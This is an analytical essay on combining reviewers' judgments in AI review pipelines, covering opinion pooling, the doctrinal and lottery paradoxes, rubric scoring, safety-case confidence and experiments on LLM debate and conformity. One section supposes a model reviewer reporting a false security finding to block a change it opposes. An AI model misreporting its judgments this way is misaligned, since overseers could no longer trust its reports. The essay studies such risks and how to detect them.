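Linear pooling means taking a weighted average of people's probabilities. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the group is 50% sure. If the third epidemiologist has less relevant experience and gets a weight of one fifth, while the others get two fifths each, the group is 46% sure.

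If a group pools its members' probabilities for every event in this way, including combinations such as "correct and secure", the results always obey the laws of probability. Elkin and Pettigrew also report a theorem that linear pooling is the only method under which the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts any probability its members all share. These conditions allow any choice of weights, whereas similar conditions on yes-or-no judgments can rule out every method except dictatorship.

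What linear pooling gives up is agreement about independence. A and B both think that correctness has no bearing on security, but the pooled figures imply otherwise. The pooled probability that the change is secure, given that it is correct, is 0.27 divided by 0.6, or 0.45, well below the unconditional 0.6. For two reviewers with weights λ and 1 − λ, the covariance is

λ(1 − λ)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

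which is zero only if one reviewer has all the weight or the two agree on one of the premises. Elkin and Pettigrew give the same result as a theorem.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. Elkin and Pettigrew cite an example from Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli in which a group that fails to preserve independence accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A company would lose money this way if one office multiplied the averages and another averaged the products, because it would buy a bet for 36 cents and be willing to sell the same bet for 27 cents.

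But the dependence can also be reasonable. Suppose a manager trusts A and B equally and then learns that the change is correct. A gave this a probability of 0.9 and B only 0.3, so the manager should now trust A three times as much as B. A's probability that the change is secure is 0.3 and B's is 0.9. Giving A three quarters of the weight and B one quarter produces 0.45, the same as the pooled figure. Elkin and Pettigrew make the same point with two people betting on a horse. After a race, the one who predicted its result better should get more weight.

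*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) studies the alternative, premise-based pooling, in which the group pools probabilities only for basic events and then derives the rest. To derive the probability of "correct and secure" from the probabilities of "correct" and "secure", the group also needs an estimate of the correlation between them, which it can get by combining the reviewers' estimates. With both averages at 0.6 and a correlation of ρ, the probability is 0.36 + 0.24ρ. A and B both think ρ is zero, so the group's probability is 0.36.

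This preserves the independence that A and B agree on but overrides their shared verdict. A company that deploys at 0.3 or above would deploy the change, although both reviewers put it at 0.27. Dietrich and List accept this because a consensus on a derived event may be spurious, which was Mongin's objection to unanimity on verdicts. Their main result is that when the premises are logically connected in certain ways, this approach leads to weighted averaging on the premises, whereas comparable conditions on yes-or-no judgments lead to dictatorship.

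When each reviewer has examined the whole change, I would prefer the average of their verdicts, because 0.36 doesn't match any reviewer's view of the change.

When each specialist has examined only one premise, the pipeline has no such verdicts to average and has to calculate the joint figure from the premises.

### Small doubts over many steps

Confidence thresholds can produce incoherent judgments even when all the reviewers agree. Suppose reviewers check twenty steps of an agent's work and approve each one with 95% confidence that it is sound. If the steps are independent, the probability that all twenty are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

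If the steps aren't independent, the probability that all twenty succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the steps all fail together or not at all, as when a single hidden fault would spoil every one. It is 0 if exactly one step fails in every run and each is equally likely to be the one that fails.

In a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 95% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 95% likely will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but the person also knows that one will. This is the lottery paradox, which Kyburg published in 1961. In the related preface paradox, from the logician David Makinson, an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. If each statement is independently 95% likely to be true,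 the chance of at least one mistake is 64% with twenty statements and over 99% with a hundred.

Douven and Romeijn (2007), in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that the lottery and the discursive dilemma have the same structure if we replace tickets with voters and probabilities with shares of the vote. In the earlier case where A, B and H each rejected a different premise, every premise had two thirds of the votes, but no reviewer accepted all three. This is a three-ticket lottery with an acceptance threshold of one half. A premise can pass with at most a share (n − m)/n of the votes against it, and the rule for preventing unendorsed verdicts, k(n − m) < n, requires these maximum shares to add up to less than one across the k premises.

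Douven and Romeijn use the parallel to prove a theorem about rules that depend only on formal features, such as how many people accept each proposition and which majorities conflict. Suppose such a rule accepts a proposition that A and B support and H rejects. If the agenda is rich enough, it also contains a proposition that only A and H support and one that only B and H support. All three have the same formal features, so the rule accepts them all. No reviewer accepts all three, and if the reviewers' positions are the only possible ones, the three cannot all be true. A formal rule can avoid this only by requiring unanimity in such cases.

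Their theorem applies even when the group's judgment on one question can depend on its votes on others. A programmer therefore can't solve the problem in general by adding a formal exception, such as "accept a majority judgment unless other majorities undermine it". The theorem doesn't cover exceptions based on what the propositions mean, such as a higher threshold for propositions about security.

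The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested treating each accepted claim as certain before considering the next. In the twenty-ticket lottery, once we accept that the first ticket will lose, each remaining ticket has an 18 in 19 chance of losing, which is just under 95%, so we accept nothing more. But Douven shows in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox* that combining this policy with the principle that high probability is enough for acceptance leads to another paradox. The policy also doesn't help with a chain of independent checks, because the probability for each remaining step stays at 95% however many the reviewers have already approved, so they approve all twenty.

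Kyburg responded by denying that someone who accepts each of several claims must also accept that they are all true. This may suit an author, but it doesn't suit a company that deploys software only if every premise holds, because deploying the software means acting on the claim that they all hold.

### Rubric scores

Many evaluations of AI systems use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research questions and write reports, a model judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. The score is the weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), adding or averaging scores in this way is also the default when developers use rubrics to train language models.

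A weighted sum is linear, so by Claussen and Røisland's result it doesn't matter whether a pipeline averages the judges' marks on each criterion or their total scores. It can matter if the judges vote. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, lets several models judge each criterion and can combine their answers by majority. Suppose three judges each fail a report on a different one of three equally weighted criteria. Each judge would score the report 67%, but every criterion passes two to one, so the report gets 100%.

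A weighted score also lets strengths make up for failures. If the software company gave its three premises equal weight and set the pass mark at 60%, it would deploy a change that was correct and in scope but insecure. A weighted score requires every criterion to be met only if the pass mark is above 100% minus the smallest weight, which is 95% for twenty equal criteria. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods generally combine criteria through a prompt or a fixed formula, without writing out the logic.

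Using the judge's probabilities instead of passes and fails helps if the goal is an average score. With twenty equally weighted criteria, each with a 95% probability of being met, the expected score is 95%, whether or not the criteria are independent. But if they are independent, the chance of meeting all twenty is about 36%, so a high expected score is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The evidence on how much the formula matters is mixed. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and judgments fixed and changed only the weighting and grouping. No method was consistently more accurate, and one weighting scheme gained just 0.27 percentage points with one judge model. For that kind of evaluation, choosing good criteria probably matters more than adjusting their weights. The comparison is much weaker evidence about replacing a weighted score with a rule that rejects anything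 with a single serious fault.

### Safety arguments with many claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which different people can check and approve separately. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how doubts about the smaller claims add up.

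One claim in a safety case about cyberattacks is that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more, and taking the model offline within another day. The illustrative probabilities for these three claims are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.43. The argument also needs four supporting claims, for example that the evidence bears on the claim it is meant to support, and including them lowers the result to 0.2.

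Multiplication assumes that the claims are independent. A more cautious method, the "sum of doubts", adds the probabilities that each claim is false and subtracts the total from one. For the three main claims, the doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, so the probability that all three are true is at least 0.3. For all seven claims, the doubts add up to more than one, so the method gives no useful lower bound. The bound holds even if the claims aren't independent, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless list independence as an assumption of this method too.

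Under either method, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven claims to be 95% confident in this one part of the argument. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, especially for claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more claims.

They also point out that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough argument can look weaker. Sometimes the drop comes only from a mistake in assigning the numbers. If a team is 90% sure of a claim, splits it into two independent parts and gives each part 90%, the total falls to 81% although nobody has learned anything. Each part should have received about 95%. But if the new claim exposes a doubt that the shorter argument left out, the lower figure is more accurate.

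If the three main claims are dependent, the probability that all of them hold can be higher than the product of their probabilities. The claims may share staff, a budget and research, so they could tend to succeed or fail together. Even then, the probability that all three hold can't exceed 0.6, the probability of the least certain one. A company can justify more confidence in a claim by finding a second argument for it. If either argument would be enough, each has a 90% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound.

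### One threshold, at the end

These errors become smaller or disappear if the pipeline carries probabilities forward and makes a single yes-or-no decision at the end. If reviewers have examined every premise, the company can ask each of them how likely all the premises are to hold, and average the answers. For A and B this gives 0.27. The company can then set the threshold according to how much harm each kind of error does. If deploying a bad change does nine times as much harm as holding back a good one, it should deploy only when the average is above 90%.

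If specialists have each examined one premise, the pipeline has to combine their probabilities and estimate how the premises depend on each other. Without that estimate, it can still calculate a range for the probability that all the premises are true. The lower end is one minus the sum of each premise's probability of being false, and the upper end is the lowest single probability. Twenty premises at 95% each give a range from 0 to 95%, which is too wide to be much use. Twenty at 99.9% give at least 98%, which may be enough.

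All this relies on the judge's probabilities being accurate. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* warns that using a model judge's probabilities pushes confident judgments close to 0 or 1, so that combining them becomes much like counting passes and fails. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that judges are less reliable on matters such as tone than on format or length, a difference that equal weights don't reflect. Carrying forward twenty probabilities of 0.999 helps little if the judge is right only 95% of the time.

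The other remedy is to have a reviewer judge the joint claim directly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites evidence that on tasks requiring a complete answer, judges who consider the whole answer with a detailed rubric do better than judges who check single criteria. Splitting the task can make it harder to notice what the whole answer is missing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) instead mainly uses separate judgments to avoid halo effects, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the marks on others. It also tests judges that read the whole rubric at once, but they still return one verdict per criterion, so the verdicts must still be combined.

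A pipeline can collect both kinds of judgment and compare them. If A gives 0.9 to correctness and 0.3 to security, A's probability for both together must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. An answer of 0.5 would be inconsistent, and a script could send the case back to A before anyone acts on it. An answer of 0.2 would mean that A is certain the change meets at least one of the two premises, which can't be inferred from the two separate figures.

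## The order of the stages and discussion between reviewers

The examples so far assume that all the answers arrive together. Many pipelines instead work in stages. Reviewers settle one question, the script records the answer, and later answers must be consistent with it. The final record is therefore always consistent, but its contents may depend on which question came first.

### The last question loses its majority

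*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies a procedure of this kind, called "priority-to-the-past". The group takes its questions one at a time. If its earlier answers imply an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer regardless of the vote. Otherwise, it follows the vote.

In the first table, everyone accepted scope, and majorities accepted correctness and security but opposed deployment. Suppose the company settles correctness, then security, then deployment. Both premises pass, so the policy requires deployment, and the vote against it has no effect. If the company instead settles deployment first, it refuses to deploy, then accepts by two to one that the change is correct. Under the policy, a correct change within scope can be refused only if it is insecure, so the script records it as insecure, although two of the three reviewers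 think it is secure.

| Question settled last | Correct? | Secure? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy? | yes | yes | yes, against a 2–1 vote |
| Secure? | yes | no, against a 2–1 vote | no |
| Correct? | no, against a 2–1 vote | yes | no |

The three questions can come in six orders. In each order, the answer to the last question goes against the majority on that question, because any two of the majority answers are compatible and together rule out the third. The change is deployed under two of the orders and refused under the other four. When it is refused, the order also determines whether the agent that wrote the change is sent to repair the input field or the handling of dates.

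List's example is a government of three people who vote on whether to spend more on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that increasing all three budgets would require higher taxes. Each budget increase has two supporters, but nobody wants to raise taxes. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects a tax rise, approves the first two budget increases it considers and then has to refuse the third. If it votes on taxes last, it has to raise them against every member's wishes. The software case with three separate objections works the same way. Deployment comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, and in those six the pipeline approves a change that all three reviewers would block.

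List proves that changing the order can reverse an answer if and only if the answers the group would give to the questions separately contradict one another. The same is true of a single person. Someone may be inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom rules out compulsory national service. The same person may also believe that national service reduces youth crime, and that it is justified if it does. They would validly conclude that national service should be rejected if they started from the first pair of beliefs, and that it should be accepted if they started from the second. A careful person can notice the conflict and give up one of the beliefs. More care of this kind wouldn't help A, B and H, because each of them is already consistent.

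Changing the voting threshold does not solve the problem of order dependence either. List shows that if a group applies the same test to every question, gives every member equal weight and always reaches an answer, then some combination of views will make the outcome depend on the order in which the group takes the questions. Requiring unanimity removes this dependence, but only because the group then leaves every disputed question open.

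A company may still have good reasons for a particular order. It might check scope first because a scope check takes much less work than a security review, and List mentions legal precedent and the difficulty of reversing a decision as other reasons for letting earlier answers constrain later ones. The company can find out whether the order mattered by having reviewers vote on every question, including those already settled, and rerunning the script in the other orders. If every order gives the same result, the company doesn't need to justify the one it used.

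### Choosing the questions

Whoever writes the list of questions has a similar power. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose three board members decide by majority whether prices will rise. The chair wants the board to say yes but knows that two members will say no. So the chair instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. The members' answers follow the pattern of the first table, so the board says yes to both questions by two to one, and these two answers together imply that prices will rise.

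An engineer could do this to the company's checklist without meaning to. In the case with three objections, all three items pass. If the checklist combined the first two into "correct and secure", A, who doubts correctness, and B, who doubts security, would both say no, and the change would fail. Combining any other pair would have the same effect. A manager who splits a broad item into narrower ones, perhaps to make reviews easier to audit, can therefore turn a refusal into an approval without any reviewer changing their opinion.

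Dietrich identifies two safeguards. The first, independence, prevents the chair from reversing the answer to a question that stays on the list by adding or removing others. Majority voting satisfies independence, so the chair had to remove the inflation question altogether. The second requires the group to respect every implicit consensus, meaning anything that each member's own answers imply, even if nobody asked about it. Dietrich shows that this amounts to requiring the group to adopt one member's complete set of answers, though the member can vary. In the case with three objections, the second safeguard would prevent deployment because no reviewer answered yes to everything.

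With both safeguards in place, however, the only rule that always gives complete and consistent answers is to follow one fixed member. This applies to the company's checklist, because the only exceptions are lists of at most two questions and lists in which each statement implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%" and "prices will rise by at most 2%".

People sometimes decide differently when the same problem is presented differently. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, explain these framing effects by supposing that the presentation changes the order in which people consider background propositions. A prompt that opens with the company's security incidents could affect a model reviewer in this way. The company can test for this by giving fresh copies of the model the same material in different orders.

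### Voting against one's own belief

Reviewers can also influence the outcome by misreporting what they think. Suppose the company uses the premise-based rule, and H learns that A has called the first change secure and B has called it insecure. H thinks it is secure but incorrect. If H says so, both premises pass and the company deploys a change that H wants to block. If H falsely calls it insecure, security fails by two to one and the company doesn't deploy it. H gets the right verdict in H's view, but the record contains a security finding that H thinks is wrong.

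In List's government, the member who cares most about defence can gain from a similar lie. If the government votes on taxes, education, health care and defence in that order, her honest vote for health care rules out the defence increase. She can get the increase by voting against health care, even though she supports it. Fixing the order in advance stops anyone from manipulating it, but doesn't remove this incentive to lie.

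List also proves that if every order would give the same outcome for a given set of votes, no single voter can gain by misreporting. The proof assumes that extra votes for a proposition never count against it, and that voters don't prefer an outcome that is further from their own views. The reverse doesn't hold, because the outcome may depend on the order even when no single reviewer has a decisive vote to misuse.

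Dietrich and List give a more general account in their 2026 paper. A reviewer can manipulate the answer to a question if the group's answer differs from the reviewer's own and the reviewer can move it closer by misreporting something. They prove that a rule that accepts any consistent set of judgments can prevent such manipulation only if it satisfies independence. H's case shows why. Under the premise-based rule, the answer on deployment depends on what reviewers report about security, so a reviewer can change that answer by lying about security.

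Their theorem adds the necessary condition that the group's answers must not change when one more reviewer adopts all of them. Averages violate this condition, and they are easy to manipulate. If three reviewers put the probability that a change is secure at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is about 0.63, and the first reviewer can lower it to 0.5 by reporting zero. The median is 0.7, and the first reviewer cannot lower it.

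But medians of linked quantities can contradict one another, as the GDP forecasts showed. Dietrich and List prove more generally that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can both prevent manipulation and always give consistent results if it accepts any consistent judgments from reviewers, treats reviewers equally and doesn't favour one set of answers over another. The conclusion-based rule prevents manipulation, because a reviewer who wants to block a change can do no better than vote to block it, but it leaves the premises unanswered.

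Dietrich and List stress that an opportunity to manipulate does not always lead to manipulation. Reviewers must also know something about the others' answers and care more about the outcome than about answering honestly. A pipeline that shows each reviewer the earlier answers gives them that knowledge. The motive seems plausible for an engineer who is sure that a change is dangerous, and perhaps for a model instructed to let nothing dangerous through.

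### Honest mistakes in a chain

H might instead have misread the server's configuration and believed that the change was insecure. The log would look the same, but the company would need a different remedy. Hiding the other answers until everyone has voted makes it harder for H to know when a lie would help, but it doesn't correct a misreading. Testing H on changes with known faults can reveal careless reading, but it may miss a reviewer who lies only when the answer could affect the verdict. To distinguish a lie from a mistake, the company could ask H again whether the change is secure, in a setting where the answer can't affect deployment. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a fresh copy of the model doesn't remember the first answer.

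Stages can also let one honest mistake lead to others. Suppose the change is sound and B and H, both reporting honestly, are wrong in their objections. If deployment comes first and security last, the script deduces from their mistaken refusal a security fault that does not exist and that only B believes in, and records it as if it were a finding about the code. If the next review of the same file starts from that record, its reviewers may reject a good change.

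### Agreeing about the disagreement

So far the reviewers haven't talked to each other. If they discussed the change until they all held the same consistent views, their majority judgments would be consistent too. But they don't need to agree that much. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a weaker condition called unidimensional alignment. It holds if we can line up the reviewers so that, for every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no.

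Suppose A, B and H differ only in how strict they are.

| | Correct? | Secure? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (lenient) | yes | yes | yes |
| B (in between) | yes | no | no |
| H (strict) | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) | no (2–1) |

The majority's answers match B's because B is in the middle of the line. With an odd number of reviewers, any majority that starts at one end of the line must include the middle reviewer, who is therefore on the winning side of every question. If that reviewer is consistent, so is the group. With an even number, the group accepts whatever both of the middle two accept, and it leaves a question open only when the vote is tied. When an odd number of reviewers line up in this way, the order of the questions has no effect and nobody can gain by misreporting.

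The reviewers in the original paradox can't form such a line. Only H doubts correctness, only B doubts security, and only A wants to deploy. A reviewer who is alone on a question must stand at one end of the line, and three reviewers can't all stand at the ends.

Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If two more reviewers joined and agreed with A on everything, the five would still not be aligned, but majorities would accept both premises and deployment, which is consistent.

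List suggests how discussion might produce alignment without agreement. The participants would have to agree on a single scale for their dispute, such as from liberal to conservative, and each question would need a cut-off point on that scale. In code review the scale could be how much risk to tolerate. This is plausible when reviewers apply the same tests more or less strictly, but much less so when one looks for wrong dates, another for ways to attack the server and another for unrequested edits. A company that chooses reviewers because they notice different things is therefore unlikely to get an aligned panel. Even when the panel is aligned, the group adopts the middle reviewer's answers, including any mistakes.

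### What drops out of the conversation

Whether discussion between models produces this kind of structure is unknown, but experiments have studied its other effects. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how much information survives discussion. They used a model to break 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements and mark those that could change someone's judgment. They gave each agent in a group some of the facts about a case and a starting position, yes or no. The agents discussed the case for three rounds, and after each round a model judge checked which facts still appeared in at least one agent's message.

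The table shows the results for the important facts in the news cases when every agent could read every other agent's messages.

| Model used for all agents | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Before the discussion, nearly all these facts appeared in the agents' messages. Passing messages along a chain didn't help GPT-4.1, which kept only 27% of the facts. The agents' positions also converged, ending up much closer together than people's positions do in real online discussions. The final positions stayed close to those the underlying model tends to take anyway, so agreement between several copies may reflect little more than that tendency.

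These figures measure what the agents still wrote down, which is not quite the same as what they remembered. Some of the loss may come from agents summarising points that everyone had already read. It is also uncertain which facts were important, since human annotators agreed only moderately on this. But the measure suits a pipeline where the next stage reads only the closing messages. An approver who receives "the reviewers discussed the input field and are satisfied" can't tell which attack B had in mind.

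### Who gives way

Other experiments examined why participants change their answers. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one model make a decision after reading the opinions of five adviser models. The questions had known answers and covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. The researchers secretly told between zero and five of the advisers to argue for a wrong answer.

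Most of the deciding models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, was right less than 10% of the time when all five advisers were misleading. More capable misleading advisers reduced accuracy more, as did longer arguments, even from a single adviser. Most of the models Ko and colleagues tested are now old, but a reasoning model was similarly susceptible.

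Following three advisers out of five can be reasonable, since their agreement is good evidence if they are honest and make their mistakes independently. The deciding model could not have known that the experimenters had arranged the majority. The result is therefore most relevant where reviewers' mistakes have a common source, such as a shared blind spot or a misleading code comment that they all read.

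Who speaks first also matters. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 everyday disputes. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations if they disagreed, and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% of cases against Gemini and 3.1% against Claude. The other two changed theirs in 28% to 41% of cases, depending on the opponent.

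When the models answered in turn, however, the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini depended strongly on what earlier speakers had said. GPT-4.1 rarely changed an answer it had already given, but it was much easier to influence before it had answered. This resembles List's procedure, in which earlier answers bind later ones, except that nobody programmed it. The disputes had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models were right to keep or change their answers. It does show that a model that changes its answers less often than the others can have more influence on the result than its single vote would give it.

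### Debate with people and with weaker models

Discussion can also correct mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects on questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, over three turns each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the 507 people in the experiments started with a false general belief about the topic.

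Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking with a single adviser, who might be defending either statement, did not improve it (51.3% before, 48.8% after), so the benefit came from hearing the arguments on both sides. Accuracy also rose when the researchers combined people's answers by a confidence-weighted vote, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk to each other after reading the debate did not improve accuracy further (63.0% before talking, 62.2% after).

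Models judging the same debates gained less reliably. With no beliefs assigned by prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. To study panels, Carro and colleagues used prompts to give some judges true beliefs and others false ones. This design put overall accuracy near 50%, so only the changes are informative. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels that had started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

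The judges mostly moved towards the majority. In panels of three copies, when consensus was optional, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When consensus was compulsory, the figures were 54% and 5%. Being right did little to stop judges from giving way. When consensus was optional, judges who alone had the right answer abandoned it in 26% of cases, while judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it in 18%.

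In seven-member panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in a mistaken minority were more likely to change their minds than judges in a correct one (28% against 11%). Panels of seven copies of one model did not benefit from discussion. This suggests that discussion helps when participants have different things to contribute. The planted beliefs are a reason for caution, though, because a model that has been told what to believe may defend the belief as an instruction.

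An older comparison, *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the best way to end a discussion depends on the task. Three agents based on the small model Llama 3 8B discussed questions and then either voted or reached a consensus. On murder mysteries that require reasoning over a long text, voting averaged 55% and consensus 28%. On two tests of general knowledge, consensus was ahead by about two and five points. Consensus groups usually stopped after one or two rounds and voting groups after three or four, so the decision method wasn't the only difference. When the researchers varied the number of rounds before a vote on one reasoning test, longer discussions were slightly less accurate on average.

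### The price of agreement

In the case with three objections, discussion could lead to either of two coherent results. If each reviewer convinces the other two, they unanimously reject all three premises and the company refuses the change for three reasons. If each gives way to the other two, all three come to believe that the change is correct, secure and in scope, and they approve it.

Before the second discussion, the company could see that three reviewers had voted to refuse a change that its premise-based rule would deploy. Afterwards the reviewers agree with one another, the verdict is consistent with the premises, and both rules approve the change, so the company has no warning if any of the objections was right.

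A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the company counts verdicts, starting with three votes to refuse, and each reviewer drops their objection with probability s, independently of the others. The company deploys if at least two reviewers drop their objections, which has probability 3s²(1 − s) + s³. Using the rates at which Carro and colleagues found that minority judges switched in panels of three copies, this is about 16% when consensus is optional and 56% when it is required. Those judges were answering a single question about science, so the figures only illustrate how conformity on separate premises can overturn a unanimous verdict.

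Reviewers are sometimes right to drop an objection. H may learn that a second page of the task description asked for the new logging module, and should then drop the objection to it. Agreement is valuable when it comes from evidence like this, so a company can require anyone who changes an answer to name the fact that changed it. It should also collect every reviewer's answers before the discussion begins, so that an approver can compare them with the final ones. Kaesberg and colleagues found that having agents draft their own solutions first improved results by up to 3.3%. If B's objection has disappeared and nobody has named a new fact, the approver can ask B to try running a command through the input field.

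## How often the two rules disagree, and which is more often right

Discussion can remove a conflict between the reviewers' answers without correcting the mistake that caused it. To interpret a conflict, or a log without any, a company needs to know how often conflicts would arise anyway. Liu and Xia (2022) point out in *The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* that data are scarce, because the classic examples come from courts and similar bodies that decide few cases and keep much of the detail private. Most estimates therefore come from probability models.

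### A formula for three reviewers

Suppose A, B and H agree that a change is within scope and vote on whether it is correct and secure. Each accepts each premise with probability r, and no answer affects any other. With three reviewers, the doctrinal paradox needs the pattern in the first table: one reviewer accepts both premises, one rejects only security and one rejects only correctness. The first has probability r², and each of the others has probability r(1 − r). There are six ways to assign the three rows to three reviewers, so the paradox has probability

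6r⁴(1 − r)².

With three premises, an unendorsed verdict requires each reviewer to reject a different premise and accept the other two, which has probability r²(1 − r) per reviewer. There are again six assignments, so the probability is

6r⁶(1 − r)³.

The two rules disagree much more often than that. The premise-based rule approves everything the conclusion-based rule approves, so their disagreement rate is the difference between their approval rates. A premise gets a majority with probability m = 3r² − 2r³, so with three premises the difference is m³ − (3r⁶ − 2r⁹).

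| Chance of accepting each premise | Two premises: rules disagree | Three premises: rules disagree | Three premises: approved against all three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.4% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 2/3 | 13.2% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 9.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

If r = 0.8 and a company puts a thousand changes a month through the three-item checklist, it should expect to deploy about thirteen of them that every reviewer would have blocked. The two-premise figures also apply to an alarm that covers two kinds of fault, if r is the chance that a reviewer does not report a given fault.

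These figures are sensitive to the correlation between each reviewer's judgments of the two premises. Suppose every reviewer still accepts each premise 80% of the time. If each reviewer either accepts both premises or rejects both, the paradox never occurs. If no reviewer ever rejects both, each accepts both with probability 0.6, only correctness with probability 0.2 and only security with probability 0.2. The paradox then has probability 6 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 14.4%.

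The frequency of the paradox also depends on how much changes differ in difficulty. If reviewers accept every premise of the easy half of changes and 60% of the premises of the hard half, they still accept 80% overall, but the paradox occurs in only about 6% of cases. A company therefore can't reliably predict how often the two rules will disagree by putting its average acceptance rate into the formula.

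### When reviewers copy one another

Now suppose that with probability c all the reviewers give the same set of answers, as if they had copied one answer sheet, and otherwise they answer independently. Three identical and consistent rows can't produce an inconsistent majority, so conflicts arise only when nobody copies. The two probabilities become

(1 − c) · 6r⁴(1 − r)² and (1 − c) · 6r⁶(1 − r)³.

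Copying can make the paradox rarer while making errors more common. Suppose a sound change has two premises, and each reviewer, including whoever filled in the copied sheet, is right about each premise 80% of the time. Three independent reviewers using the premise-based rule wrongly refuse the change about 20% of the time. If they all copy one sheet, they wrongly refuse it 36% of the time, because one mistake on the sheet is enough. If they copy in nine cases out of ten, the paradox falls from 9.8% to 1.0% of cases, but wrong refusals rise to 34%. When the change has one fault, the same amount of copying raises wrong approvals from 9% to 15%.

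Three independent reviewers who are right 95.6% of the time would also produce a paradox in about 1% of sound changes, but they would wrongly refuse only about 1% of those changes. A low rate of conflict is therefore weak evidence of reliability, because it can come from either an excellent panel or a mediocre one whose members repeat each other. The company has to test the panels on changes whose faults it already knows to tell them apart. The same test could measure how often its models make the same mistakes.

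### What happens as panels grow

A company can run a model a hundred times on the same change, so large panels are practical. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how the probability of the paradox changes as a group grows. He published the final version as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). He assumed that all reviewers have the same probabilities of giving each consistent set of answers and that they answer independently of one another, though a reviewer's answers to the two premises may be related.

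| Accepts both / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 reviewers | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11% | 32% | 71% | over 99% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |

In a large group, the share of reviewers who give each set of answers comes close to its probability. The paradox therefore becomes almost certain if each reviewer has more than a 50% chance of accepting each premise but less than a 50% chance of accepting both. It almost disappears if the chance of accepting both is above 50%, or if the chance of accepting either premise is below 50%. The last two rows lie on opposite sides of this boundary, so their paradox rates are nearly the same for three reviewers but move apart as the group grows. In the first row, each premise is equally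 likely to pass or fail, so both pass a quarter of the time. Most members of a large group hardly ever accept both, so the paradox occurs in nearly all of those cases.

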